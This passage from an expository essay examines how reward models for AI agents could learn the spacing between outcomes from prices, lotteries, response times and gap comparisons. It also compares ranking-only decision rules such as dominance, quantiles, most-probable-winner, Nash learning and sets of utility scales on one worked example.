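The assumption that someone's utility is the score of a response plus the money they have left also implies that, if they maximise expected utility, they are indifferent to every fair bet over money. Many people turn such bets down, so what they would pay for a guaranteed improvement doesn't show which gambles between responses they would accept.

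The annotators also never had to pay the prices they gave, so they could have exaggerated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics that found real and hypothetical prices are not very different. Exaggeration would be harmless if everyone tripled every price, since that changes only the unit. It would matter if annotators doubled their prices for medical answers, because caring about health seems admirable, but gave honest prices for poems. They were also pricing answers to other people's questions, so they had to guess how much a stranger would care.

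### Asking annotators about gambles

Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work could use lottery choices as another source of cardinal feedback. Lottery choices would identify vNM utility directly, and they can put improvements on different prompts on the same scale. If an annotator is indifferent between a better poem for certain and a 20% chance of a better medical answer, the medical improvement is worth five times as much to them.

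Lottery questions are especially useful for scoring disasters. In the earlier example, the safe act leads to an outcome that scores 3, while the bold act leads to either an outcome that scores 5 or a disaster. Suppose an annotator finds the two acts equally good when the chance of disaster is q. The disaster's score is then 5 − 2/q, which is −5 if the annotator answers 20% and about −50 if the answer is 3.6%. A few such questions could settle a choice that might otherwise take almost 200 million comparisons.

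But the answers depend on how people treat small probabilities. If a disaster scores −62, someone who maximises expected utility would accept about a 3% chance of it. An annotator who treats a 1% chance as if it were 3% would accept only a 1% chance, and the formula would score the disaster at −195. The chain of even-chance gambles described earlier avoids this problem, but it needs several carefully matched answers for each outcome.

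Annotators also differ in how cautious they are. Two people might agree that B lies 60% of the way from C to A in welfare, but one might give an indifference probability of 0.6 and the other 0.775. Averaging their answers gives 0.69, which matches neither person's attitude to risk. Designers would have to decide whose caution the agent should adopt. Designers could also limit the number of difficult questions by using lotteries only as anchors.

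### Why quick choices suggest large gaps

Response times take almost no effort to collect, and people usually choose faster when one option is much better than the other. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total favours one option by a fixed amount. When one option is much better, the total moves quickly towards it. Near-ties take longest, even though little is at stake, because it takes time to discover that the options are almost equally good.

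Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply a simple version of this model to reward learning. If d is the gap between two scores and the required amount of evidence is 1, then

P(better option wins) = 1/(1 + e^(−2d)), and average decision time = tanh(d)/d.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a different unit. Gaps of 2 and 4 produce win rates of 98.2% and 99.97%, which are hard to tell apart in a small sample. The average decision times are 0.48 and 0.25, so the larger gap roughly halves the time. For reward functions that are linear in known features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when learning from choices alone, but only polynomially with response times added. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds that response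 times add useful information where preferences are strong.

This could help with outcomes that nearly everyone ranks last, but the formula covers only the time people spend deciding. With long responses, annotators may spend most of the recorded time reading. A small error in estimating reading time could then hide the difference between a large gap and an enormous one.

In this model, response times also reveal the same gaps as unlimited comparisons would. They reduce the number of comparisons needed to estimate the Bradley–Terry scale, but the scale still doesn't measure welfare. For example, an annotator may notice a spelling mistake instantly but take minutes to find a dangerous error in medical advice.

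### What times reveal without a formula

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can reveal preferences without assumptions about the shape of the noise. Suppose that 60% of the time x seems 1 unit better than y to someone, and the rest of the time y seems 10 units better. This person would choose x more often, even though x is worse by 3.4 units on average. Response times would be evidence of this, because the person would choose y very quickly.

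Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that larger momentary gaps produce faster choices, by the same rule for both options. Let p be the share of choices that x wins, and let Fₓ(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of each option's wins that happen by time t. They prove that x is at least as good as y on average if

p·Fₓ(t) ≥ (1 − p)·F_y(t) for every t.

Choices and response times together show which option is better, but not by how much. Benkert, Liu and Netzer explain in *Time is Knowledge* (2024) that these data reveal only a combination of the gaps in value between options and the unknown curve that turns those gaps into response times. To recover the relative sizes of the gaps, an analyst needs to know that curve up to a change of unit.

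In the Pell Grant example, the same response times can support opposite decisions, depending on the curve. Suppose the 80% of students who would rather not read about the grant take 10 seconds to choose, and the 20% who would benefit take 1 second. If time is inversely proportional to the gap, the second group cares ten times as much, so mentioning the grant raises average welfare by 1.2, as before. If time is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, the second group cares only 3.2 times as much, and mentioning the grant lowers average welfare by 0.17.

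Response times can still improve predictions. In an experiment with 31 people, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ranked 17 snacks using only choices and response times from comparisons with one reference snack. According to Benkert and colleagues, the rankings correctly predicted about 80% of choices between the other pairs, compared with 74% for a standard logit model. This is encouraging evidence that response times help rank options, but the experiment didn't test how far apart the snacks were in value.

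### Response times in happiness surveys

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, use the same idea to address Bond and Lang's reversals. Someone who quickly answers "happy" is probably further above the threshold for that answer than someone who hesitates. Response times therefore help distinguish between people who choose the same answer.

Liu and Netzer tested this in an online survey of about 8,000 people. After people gave an initial answer such as "rather happy", they were asked to choose between "very happy" and "moderately happy". Those who then chose the more extreme answer had usually answered the first question faster. The difference was significant at the 1% level in 25 of 28 comparisons. Because some people are faster in general, Liu and Netzer adjusted each person's times by how long they took to state their marital status.

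With two answer categories, Liu and Netzer could confidently rank different groups' average satisfaction with work and social life, but often not their average patience. Overall happiness fell in between. With three categories, response times didn't help with the middle one, because a person moving away from one threshold moves closer to the other. They therefore suggest that a survey with two answer categories and recorded response times may be better than one with more categories.

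Benkert and colleagues used 3,743 of these responses to test whether extra income adds less happiness at higher incomes. They found data consistent with this and clearly rejected the opposite pattern. Their test assumes that happiness and response time are related in the same way across income groups. The result matters for feedback given as prices because, if it is right, a rich annotator's dollar represents less welfare than a poor annotator's.

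### Training on a ranking of gaps

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid assuming a particular curve between times and gaps. Their method sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, then trains a reward model to give the faster ones larger gaps. It adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of the list. For a faster comparison with gap d₁ and a slower one with gap d₂, training maximises

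e^(d₁)/(e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂)/(e^(d₂) + 1).

The first factor rewards putting the faster comparison at the top, and the second rewards putting the slower one above zero. With only one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Suppes and Winet showed that a complete ranking of gaps over enough outcomes could determine an interval scale. With limited data, though, the exponentials in this formula still influence the spacing.

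In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the Bradley–Terry model. Kaufmann and colleagues measured spacing by the correlation between the sizes of the learned gaps and the true ones. This measure tests more than accuracy does, but it is quite lenient. If the true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that learns their squares still gets a correlation of 0.91.

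Response times performed poorly on a real dataset of text preferences from 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this was because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. The best signal was agreement among the four people who judged each pair. Using it raised scores on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. But this agreement is a win rate from only four judgments, so it has the same weakness as other win rates.

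### Strength ratings and comparisons of gaps

The crowdworkers had also labelled each preference "slight" or "clear". Training the reward model to give clear preferences larger gaps than slight ones improved its score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Two labels can't distinguish a clear preference about spelling from a clear preference about safety. A scale with more levels could, but its steps might be unequal, and one annotator's 3 might be another's 5. ResponseRank avoids this mismatch between annotators by comparing each annotator's ratings only with their own other ratings, so it can't show whether one annotator cares more than another.

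Asking people which of two improvements matters more avoids rating scales, money and probabilities, and the improvements can be on different prompts. For example, the two developers with identical labels would answer differently if asked whether the medical improvement or the poetic one mattered more. Their answers would provide information beyond the ordinal labels covered by Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem.

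For disasters, annotators would have to judge whether one gap is many times larger than another. The safe act has the higher expected score only if the drop from the safe outcome to the disaster is more than nine times the rise from the safe outcome to the good one. Annotators could judge "nine times" directly, or compare the drop with a series of nine equal improvements. Both are harder than picking the better of two responses, and people may compare ratios when the question asks about differences. The small gain from "slight" and "clear" labels is only weak evidence against asking annotators to compare gaps directly, since those labels contain much less information.

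| Feedback | Scale it could identify | Main assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | Gaps measured in money | Each dollar has the same value, and people answer sincerely | Prices understate disasters and depend on wealth |
| Lottery questions | vNM utility | People maximise expected utility at the stated odds | Answers mix welfare with caution and probability weighting |
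| Response times | Gaps in how easily people tell options apart | A known relation between gaps and decision times | Reading time, and important differences that are hard to notice |
| Strength ratings | A rough order of gaps | Each annotator uses the labels consistently | Few levels, unequal steps and different uses of the scale |
| Comparisons of gaps | An interval scale of welfare differences | People judge differences consistently over many outcomes | Difficult judgments, and confusion between differences and ratios |

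## Can an agent choose under risk with only a ranking?

Extra feedback costs annotators effort, and each kind brings its own assumptions about what the distances mean. A designer might therefore prefer a decision rule that doesn't use distances at all. Several exist, and they disagree even on small problems. Suppose an agent knows only that A is better than B and B is better than C, and has four options:

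| Option | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Bold | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| Poor | 45% | 0% | 55% |

If C scores 0, A scores 1 and B scores k, the expected scores are k for Sure, 0.3 + 0.6k for Mixed, 0.51 for Bold and 0.45 for Poor. An agent that maximises expected score therefore picks Bold if k is below 0.35, Mixed if k is between 0.35 and 0.75, and Sure if k is above 0.75. It never picks Poor.

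### Acting only on dominance

The climb formula showed that if one lottery has at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level, it has at least as high an expected score on every increasing scale. The converse is also true. Number the outcomes from 1 (worst) to n (best), and let Dᵢ be lottery L's chance of getting outcome i or better, minus lottery M's. Then

E_L[s] − E_M[s] = Σ [s(i) − s(i − 1)] · Dᵢ, summing from i = 2 to n.

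Suppose Dⱼ is negative for some level j. Choose a scale on which the step up to j has length 1 and every other step has length ε > 0. The sum is then at most Dⱼ + (n − 2)ε, which is negative if ε is small enough, so M has the higher expected score on that scale. Dominance is therefore the same as agreement among all increasing scales.

Here Bold dominates Poor, but none of the other three options dominates another. Almost no decision theorists think an agent should choose a dominated option, and even risk-weighted theories rule it out. But this rule settles few choices. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that dominance alone doesn't require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10.

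The rule also ranks a smaller share of lottery pairs as the number of outcomes grows. If every way of dividing the probability among n outcomes is equally likely, the chance that one of two random lotteries dominates the other is 2/n, which is two thirds for three outcomes, 20% for ten and 2% for a hundred. This follows from counting possible orderings, because the chances of reaching each level behave like n − 1 random numbers sorted by size.

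### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney proposes dominance as a complete theory of rational choice, in which an agent may choose any option that no other option dominates. Tarsney argues that dominance settles many more cases once we include the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world.

Suppose an act has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. Considered on their own, neither option dominates the other. But an agent that cares about the total value in the world doesn't know the background value, meaning how much there is already. If each life counts as one unit, then for any threshold, the act raises the total to the threshold when it saves two lives and the background is short by no more than 2 units. It lowers the total below the threshold when it causes the death and the background is above the threshold by less than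 1 unit. The first range of background values is twice as wide as the second. So if the probability density of the background never varies by more than a factor of 2 within three units, the act improves the chance of reaching every threshold, and therefore dominates doing nothing.

Tarsney calculates this for a background that has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its central value. An act that causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two lives with probability p has a positive expected value when p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing when p is above about 0.2523. If the act could save 2,000 lives instead of two, the thresholds are 0.00025 and 0.0030. The agent must therefore behave almost like an expected-value maximiser in ordinary cases but may turn down some long shots.

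Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that whenever one gamble has a higher mean than another, adding some independent background risk to both makes the one with the higher mean stochastically dominant. The background risk needs thick tails, but it doesn't have to be enormous. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough.

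For learned scores, the main objection to Tarsney's argument is that it still requires information about the spacing between outcomes. Tarsney acknowledges that dominance itself is ordinal but the argument assumes that one can add the value of an act to the value of the background. An agent could in principle get such a scale from a ranking of combinations, as in conjoint measurement, but not from a ranking of A, B and C alone.

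It also seems odd that uncertainty about distant galaxies should determine whether to take a risk here. Tarsney replies with the case of Methuselah, the only being who will ever exist. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500, and either choice seems reasonable. But if a box will later add or subtract a random and probably much larger number of years, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given total. Methuselah also loses a reason to play it safe, because the safe option no longer guarantees 100 years.

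I find this convincing only until he opens the box.

If Methuselah could look inside before choosing, both options would be permissible again, whatever number he found. The theory therefore requires him to gamble only while he doesn't know the number. This violates a principle Kosonen discusses in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, that if one option isn't better than another given any possible answer to a question, it shouldn't be better before we know the answer.

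An agent acting for one patient might also care only about the difference it makes to that patient, and so ignore the background. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show that combining this attitude with risk aversion leads to choices that are dominated when judged by the total. This is a serious criticism of someone trying to make the world better, but less so of an assistant whose job is to look after one person.

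### Choosing by a quantile

An agent can also avoid relying on spacing by judging each lottery by a single point in its ranking, such as the median. The median is the outcome at which the probabilities, added up from the worst outcome, reach 50%. For Mixed, C brings the total to 10% and B to 70%, so the median is B. For Bold, C brings the total only to 49%, so the median is A.

As Stevens pointed out, an order-preserving relabelling doesn't change which outcome is the median, so the option with the best median stays the same. The same is true of the 10th percentile or any other quantile. For that reason, Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied choosing the option with the best outcome at a given quantile as a model of rational behaviour.

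An agent that maximises the median picks Bold however terrible C is, even though Bold has a 49% chance of C. It is also indifferent between Bold and an option with a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of B, although the second option dominates Bold.

A lower quantile makes the agent more careful. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) covers the full range of these rules, from judging an option by its worst outcome to judging it by its best. But an agent that uses the 5th percentile still ignores a 4% chance of catastrophe, and one that looks only at the worst outcome would never cross the street for a $10 bill, because it might be hit by a car. Designers have to choose the quantile themselves, and they can't work out the right one from welfare data, however much they have.

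Quantile rules also violate independence. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of getting C whatever it chooses, and otherwise gets the option it chose. Bold now leads to A only 40.8% of the time, so its median outcome is C, while the median outcome of Sure is still B. The agent switches from Bold to Sure because of a risk that is the same for both.

Manski's other rule maximises the chance of reaching a chosen level. The agent picks Sure if that level is B and Bold if it is A. This makes sense when one threshold, such as survival, matters far more than anything else.

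*Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* applies quantiles to health policy, with people in place of possible outcomes.

A quantile is attractive because it needs only ordinal utility, as the paper notes for individual choices. But a planner who judged policies by the median person's welfare would ignore how badly off the sickest 49% were.

### Choosing what is more likely to turn out better

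An agent could also compare two lotteries by imagining one draw from each and choosing the lottery that is more likely to give the better outcome. *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* (Blavatskyy, 2006) gives axioms for this rule. Bold beats Sure by 51% to 49%. Mixed beats Sure by 30% to 10% and Bold by 44.1% to 35.7%, with ties the rest of the time, so the agent picks Mixed.

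That choice is sensible here, but the rule ignores how much better or worse an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes Frank Jackson's case of a doctor with three drugs for a skin complaint. One will relieve it, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell the last two apart. With utilities of 90 for relief, 100 for a cure and −100 for death, the safe drug is clearly best. If a faint clue made one of the other two 51% likely to be the cure, the rule would prescribe it, although its expected utility would be only 2.

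The rule can also go round in circles. The statistician Bradley Efron designed four dice that show this:

| Die | Faces | Beats, two times in three |
|---|---|---|
| W | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | X |
| X | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Y |
| Y | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Z |
| Z | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | W |

For example, Z shows a 5 half the time and always beats W. The other half of the time it shows a 1, which wins only when W shows a 0, a third of the time, so Z's chance of winning is ½ + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔. The numbers on the faces only rank seven outcomes, so changing the gaps between them while keeping their order doesn't change the chances of winning. An agent with these preferences could lose money in a cycle of trades, as in the standard argument for transitivity.

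The problem is worse if the agent compares options state by state, which *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) allows. Suppose the agent ranks A above B and B above C. In three equally likely states, one option gives A, B and C, a second gives B, C and A, and a third gives C, A and B. All three options are the same lottery, because each gives every outcome with probability one third. But the first beats the second in two of the three states, the second beats the third in two, and the third beats the first in two.

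### Utilities for pairs

Peter Fishburn developed a theory that permits such cycles. It gives a number φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes, representing how strongly the person prefers x to y, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). If L gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ and M gives xⱼ with probability qⱼ, the person prefers L when

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼ · φ(xᵢ, xⱼ) > 0.

Fishburn called this skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the sum is the difference in expected utility, so expected utility theory is a special case. If φ is 1 when x is better, −1 when it is worse and 0 for a tie, the person chooses the option more likely to turn out better. Only this second version works without distances between outcomes. In general, φ needs more measurement than a utility function, because it has a separate value for every pair of outcomes.

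An agent with cyclic preferences can still choose if it can randomise. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, any finite set of options has a mixture, called a maximal lottery, that no option in the set beats. For Efron's dice, a fair coin toss between X and Z is one such mixture. Against W, X wins a third of the time and Z two thirds, so the mixture wins half the time. Against Y the figures for X and Z are reversed, so the mixture again wins half the time. X and Z tie with each other, so neither beats the mixture. Fishburn's *SSB utility theory* (1984) bases its account of choice on such maximally preferred options.

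The case for this approach is stronger when an agent acts for many people. In *Arrovian Aggregation via Pairwise Utilitarianism*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) add up people's SSB utilities and ask when the result satisfies two standard conditions for fair aggregation, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The largest set of preferences that allows both is one in which each person's ranking of outcomes determines their preferences between lotteries. But this result only shows which preferences can be combined under these conditions, and people who care about the size of a loss don't have such preferences.

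### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) applies the same idea to language models. Its preference model takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, rather than scoring each response separately. The probability that one language model beats another is the average of this estimate over the responses they give. The goal of training is a model that no other model beats more than half the time. When two copies of such a model compete, neither could win more often by changing its responses, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. Such a model is also a maximal lottery over responses.

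*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains the advantage of Nash learning over ordinary reward models, which use a link function and therefore cannot represent cyclic preferences. Later work has extended Nash learning to fixed datasets. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that adding a KL penalty to Nash learning gives the game exactly one equilibrium. The paper studies risk-sensitive versions of such games.

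Nash learning uses preference probabilities instead of distances between scores. If one response beats every other more than half the time, the game without a penalty always selects it, whatever the margins. The margins affect the result when the preferences form a cycle. Suppose response 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3, each 60% of the time, while 3 wins 90% of the time against 1. The equilibrium then uses responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If all three win rates were 60%, it would use each response a third of the time.

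With a KL penalty, margins matter even without a cycle. Let w(y) be the chance that response y beats a response from the trained model itself. At the equilibrium,

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(w(y)/β).

This is the earlier formula for penalised training, with a win rate in place of the score. If β is 0.1, raising a response's win rate from 50% to 60% multiplies its weight by 2.7, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by only 1.09.

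These probabilities have an advantage over fitted scores because one can estimate them as frequencies without assuming a link function. They still don't measure how much is at stake. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved a limit on how much average utility Nash learning can lose as a result, but it holds only under their assumptions about how people choose.

### Keeping a set of scales

The remaining approach is to admit that several scales fit the evidence and keep all of them. In 1962, Aumann, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who can't compare every pair of lotteries. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, later proved that if such preferences satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom, there is a set U of utility functions such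 that

L is at least as good as M exactly when E_L[u] ≥ E_M[u] for every u in U.

The proof covers any compact set of outcomes, including every finite set. The rule is ordinary expected utility when U contains a single function, and stochastic dominance when U contains every increasing function. A designer with some evidence about spacing can use a set between these two, and the rule then amounts to acting only on choices that pass the rescaling test.

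With three outcomes, expected scores are linear in k, so the agent needs to check only the highest and lowest plausible values. For a survey answer of 6 out of 10, plausible curvature allows k to range from 0.31 to 0.89, and no option has the highest expected score across that whole range. But if the person also says that the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A, and that B is worse than an outcome three quarters of the way from C to A, then k lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Mixed has the highest expected score throughout that range, so the agent can choose it without knowing k exactly.

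When the scales rank the options differently, the agent needs some other way to act, such as asking the person or keeping to a default. If it chooses freely whenever it is undecided, it can end up with an option it knows is worse than the one it had. Suppose B⁺ is slightly better than B. With the wide range of k, the agent is undecided between B⁺ and Bold, and between Bold and B, so it might trade B⁺ for Bold and then Bold for B.

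One remedy is to pick a single scale that respects all the agent's definite preferences and stick to it. In a 2002 manuscript of their paper, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove that such a scale exists under their axioms, but note that the scale no longer shows where the agent was undecided. An agent that settled on k = 0.6 would choose Mixed consistently, but its choices would not show that the evidence also allowed Bold or Sure.

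A cautious designer might instead judge each option by its lowest expected score on any scale in the set. The result then depends on an arbitrary choice of which outcomes to fix at 0 and 1. If C is always 0 and A is always 1, the lowest scores are 0.31 for Sure, 0.49 for Mixed and 0.51 for Bold, so the agent picks Bold. If B is always 0 and A is always 1, C can be as low as −8.1. The lowest scores are then 0 for Sure, −0.51 for Mixed and −3.45 for Bold, so the agent picks Sure. Changing the zero and unit of one scale doesn't change how that scale ranks the options, but it can change the result of this rule because the rule compares numbers from different scales.

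*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* avoids the problem by using certainty equivalents. For each scale, the agent finds the sure outcome that is as good as the lottery, then judges the lottery by the worst of these sure outcomes. Sure is always worth B. Mixed is worth less than B when k is above 0.75, and Bold when k is above 0.51, so with the wide range the agent picks Sure. The agent takes a gamble over a sure outcome only if the gamble is better on every scale. With only a ranking, the set contains every increasing scale. If there are also enough outcomes between the lottery's best and worst, the worst certainty equivalent falls to the lottery's worst outcome, and the rule becomes as cautious as the most cautious quantile rule.

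### The rules on the shared problem

| Rule | Choice | What designers must supply besides the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dominated options | Sure, Mixed or Bold | A way to choose among the rest |
| Best median | Bold | The choice of quantile |
| Best worst outcome | Sure | Nothing |
| More likely to turn out better | Mixed | A way out of cycles |
| Agreement among scales, k from 0.31 to 0.89 | Sure, Mixed or Bold | The range, and a way to choose among the rest |
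| Agreement among scales, k from 0.5 to 0.75 | Mixed | The narrower range |
| Best of the lowest certainty equivalents, k from 0.31 to 0.89 | Sure | The range |

Two of the rules pick Mixed, but they would disagree if C were a catastrophe. Any reasonable scale would then put B almost as high as A, with k close to 1, so the rule based on agreement among scales would pick Sure. The rule that picks the option more likely to turn out better would still pick Mixed, despite its 10% chance of C, because the ranking of the three outcomes would be unchanged.
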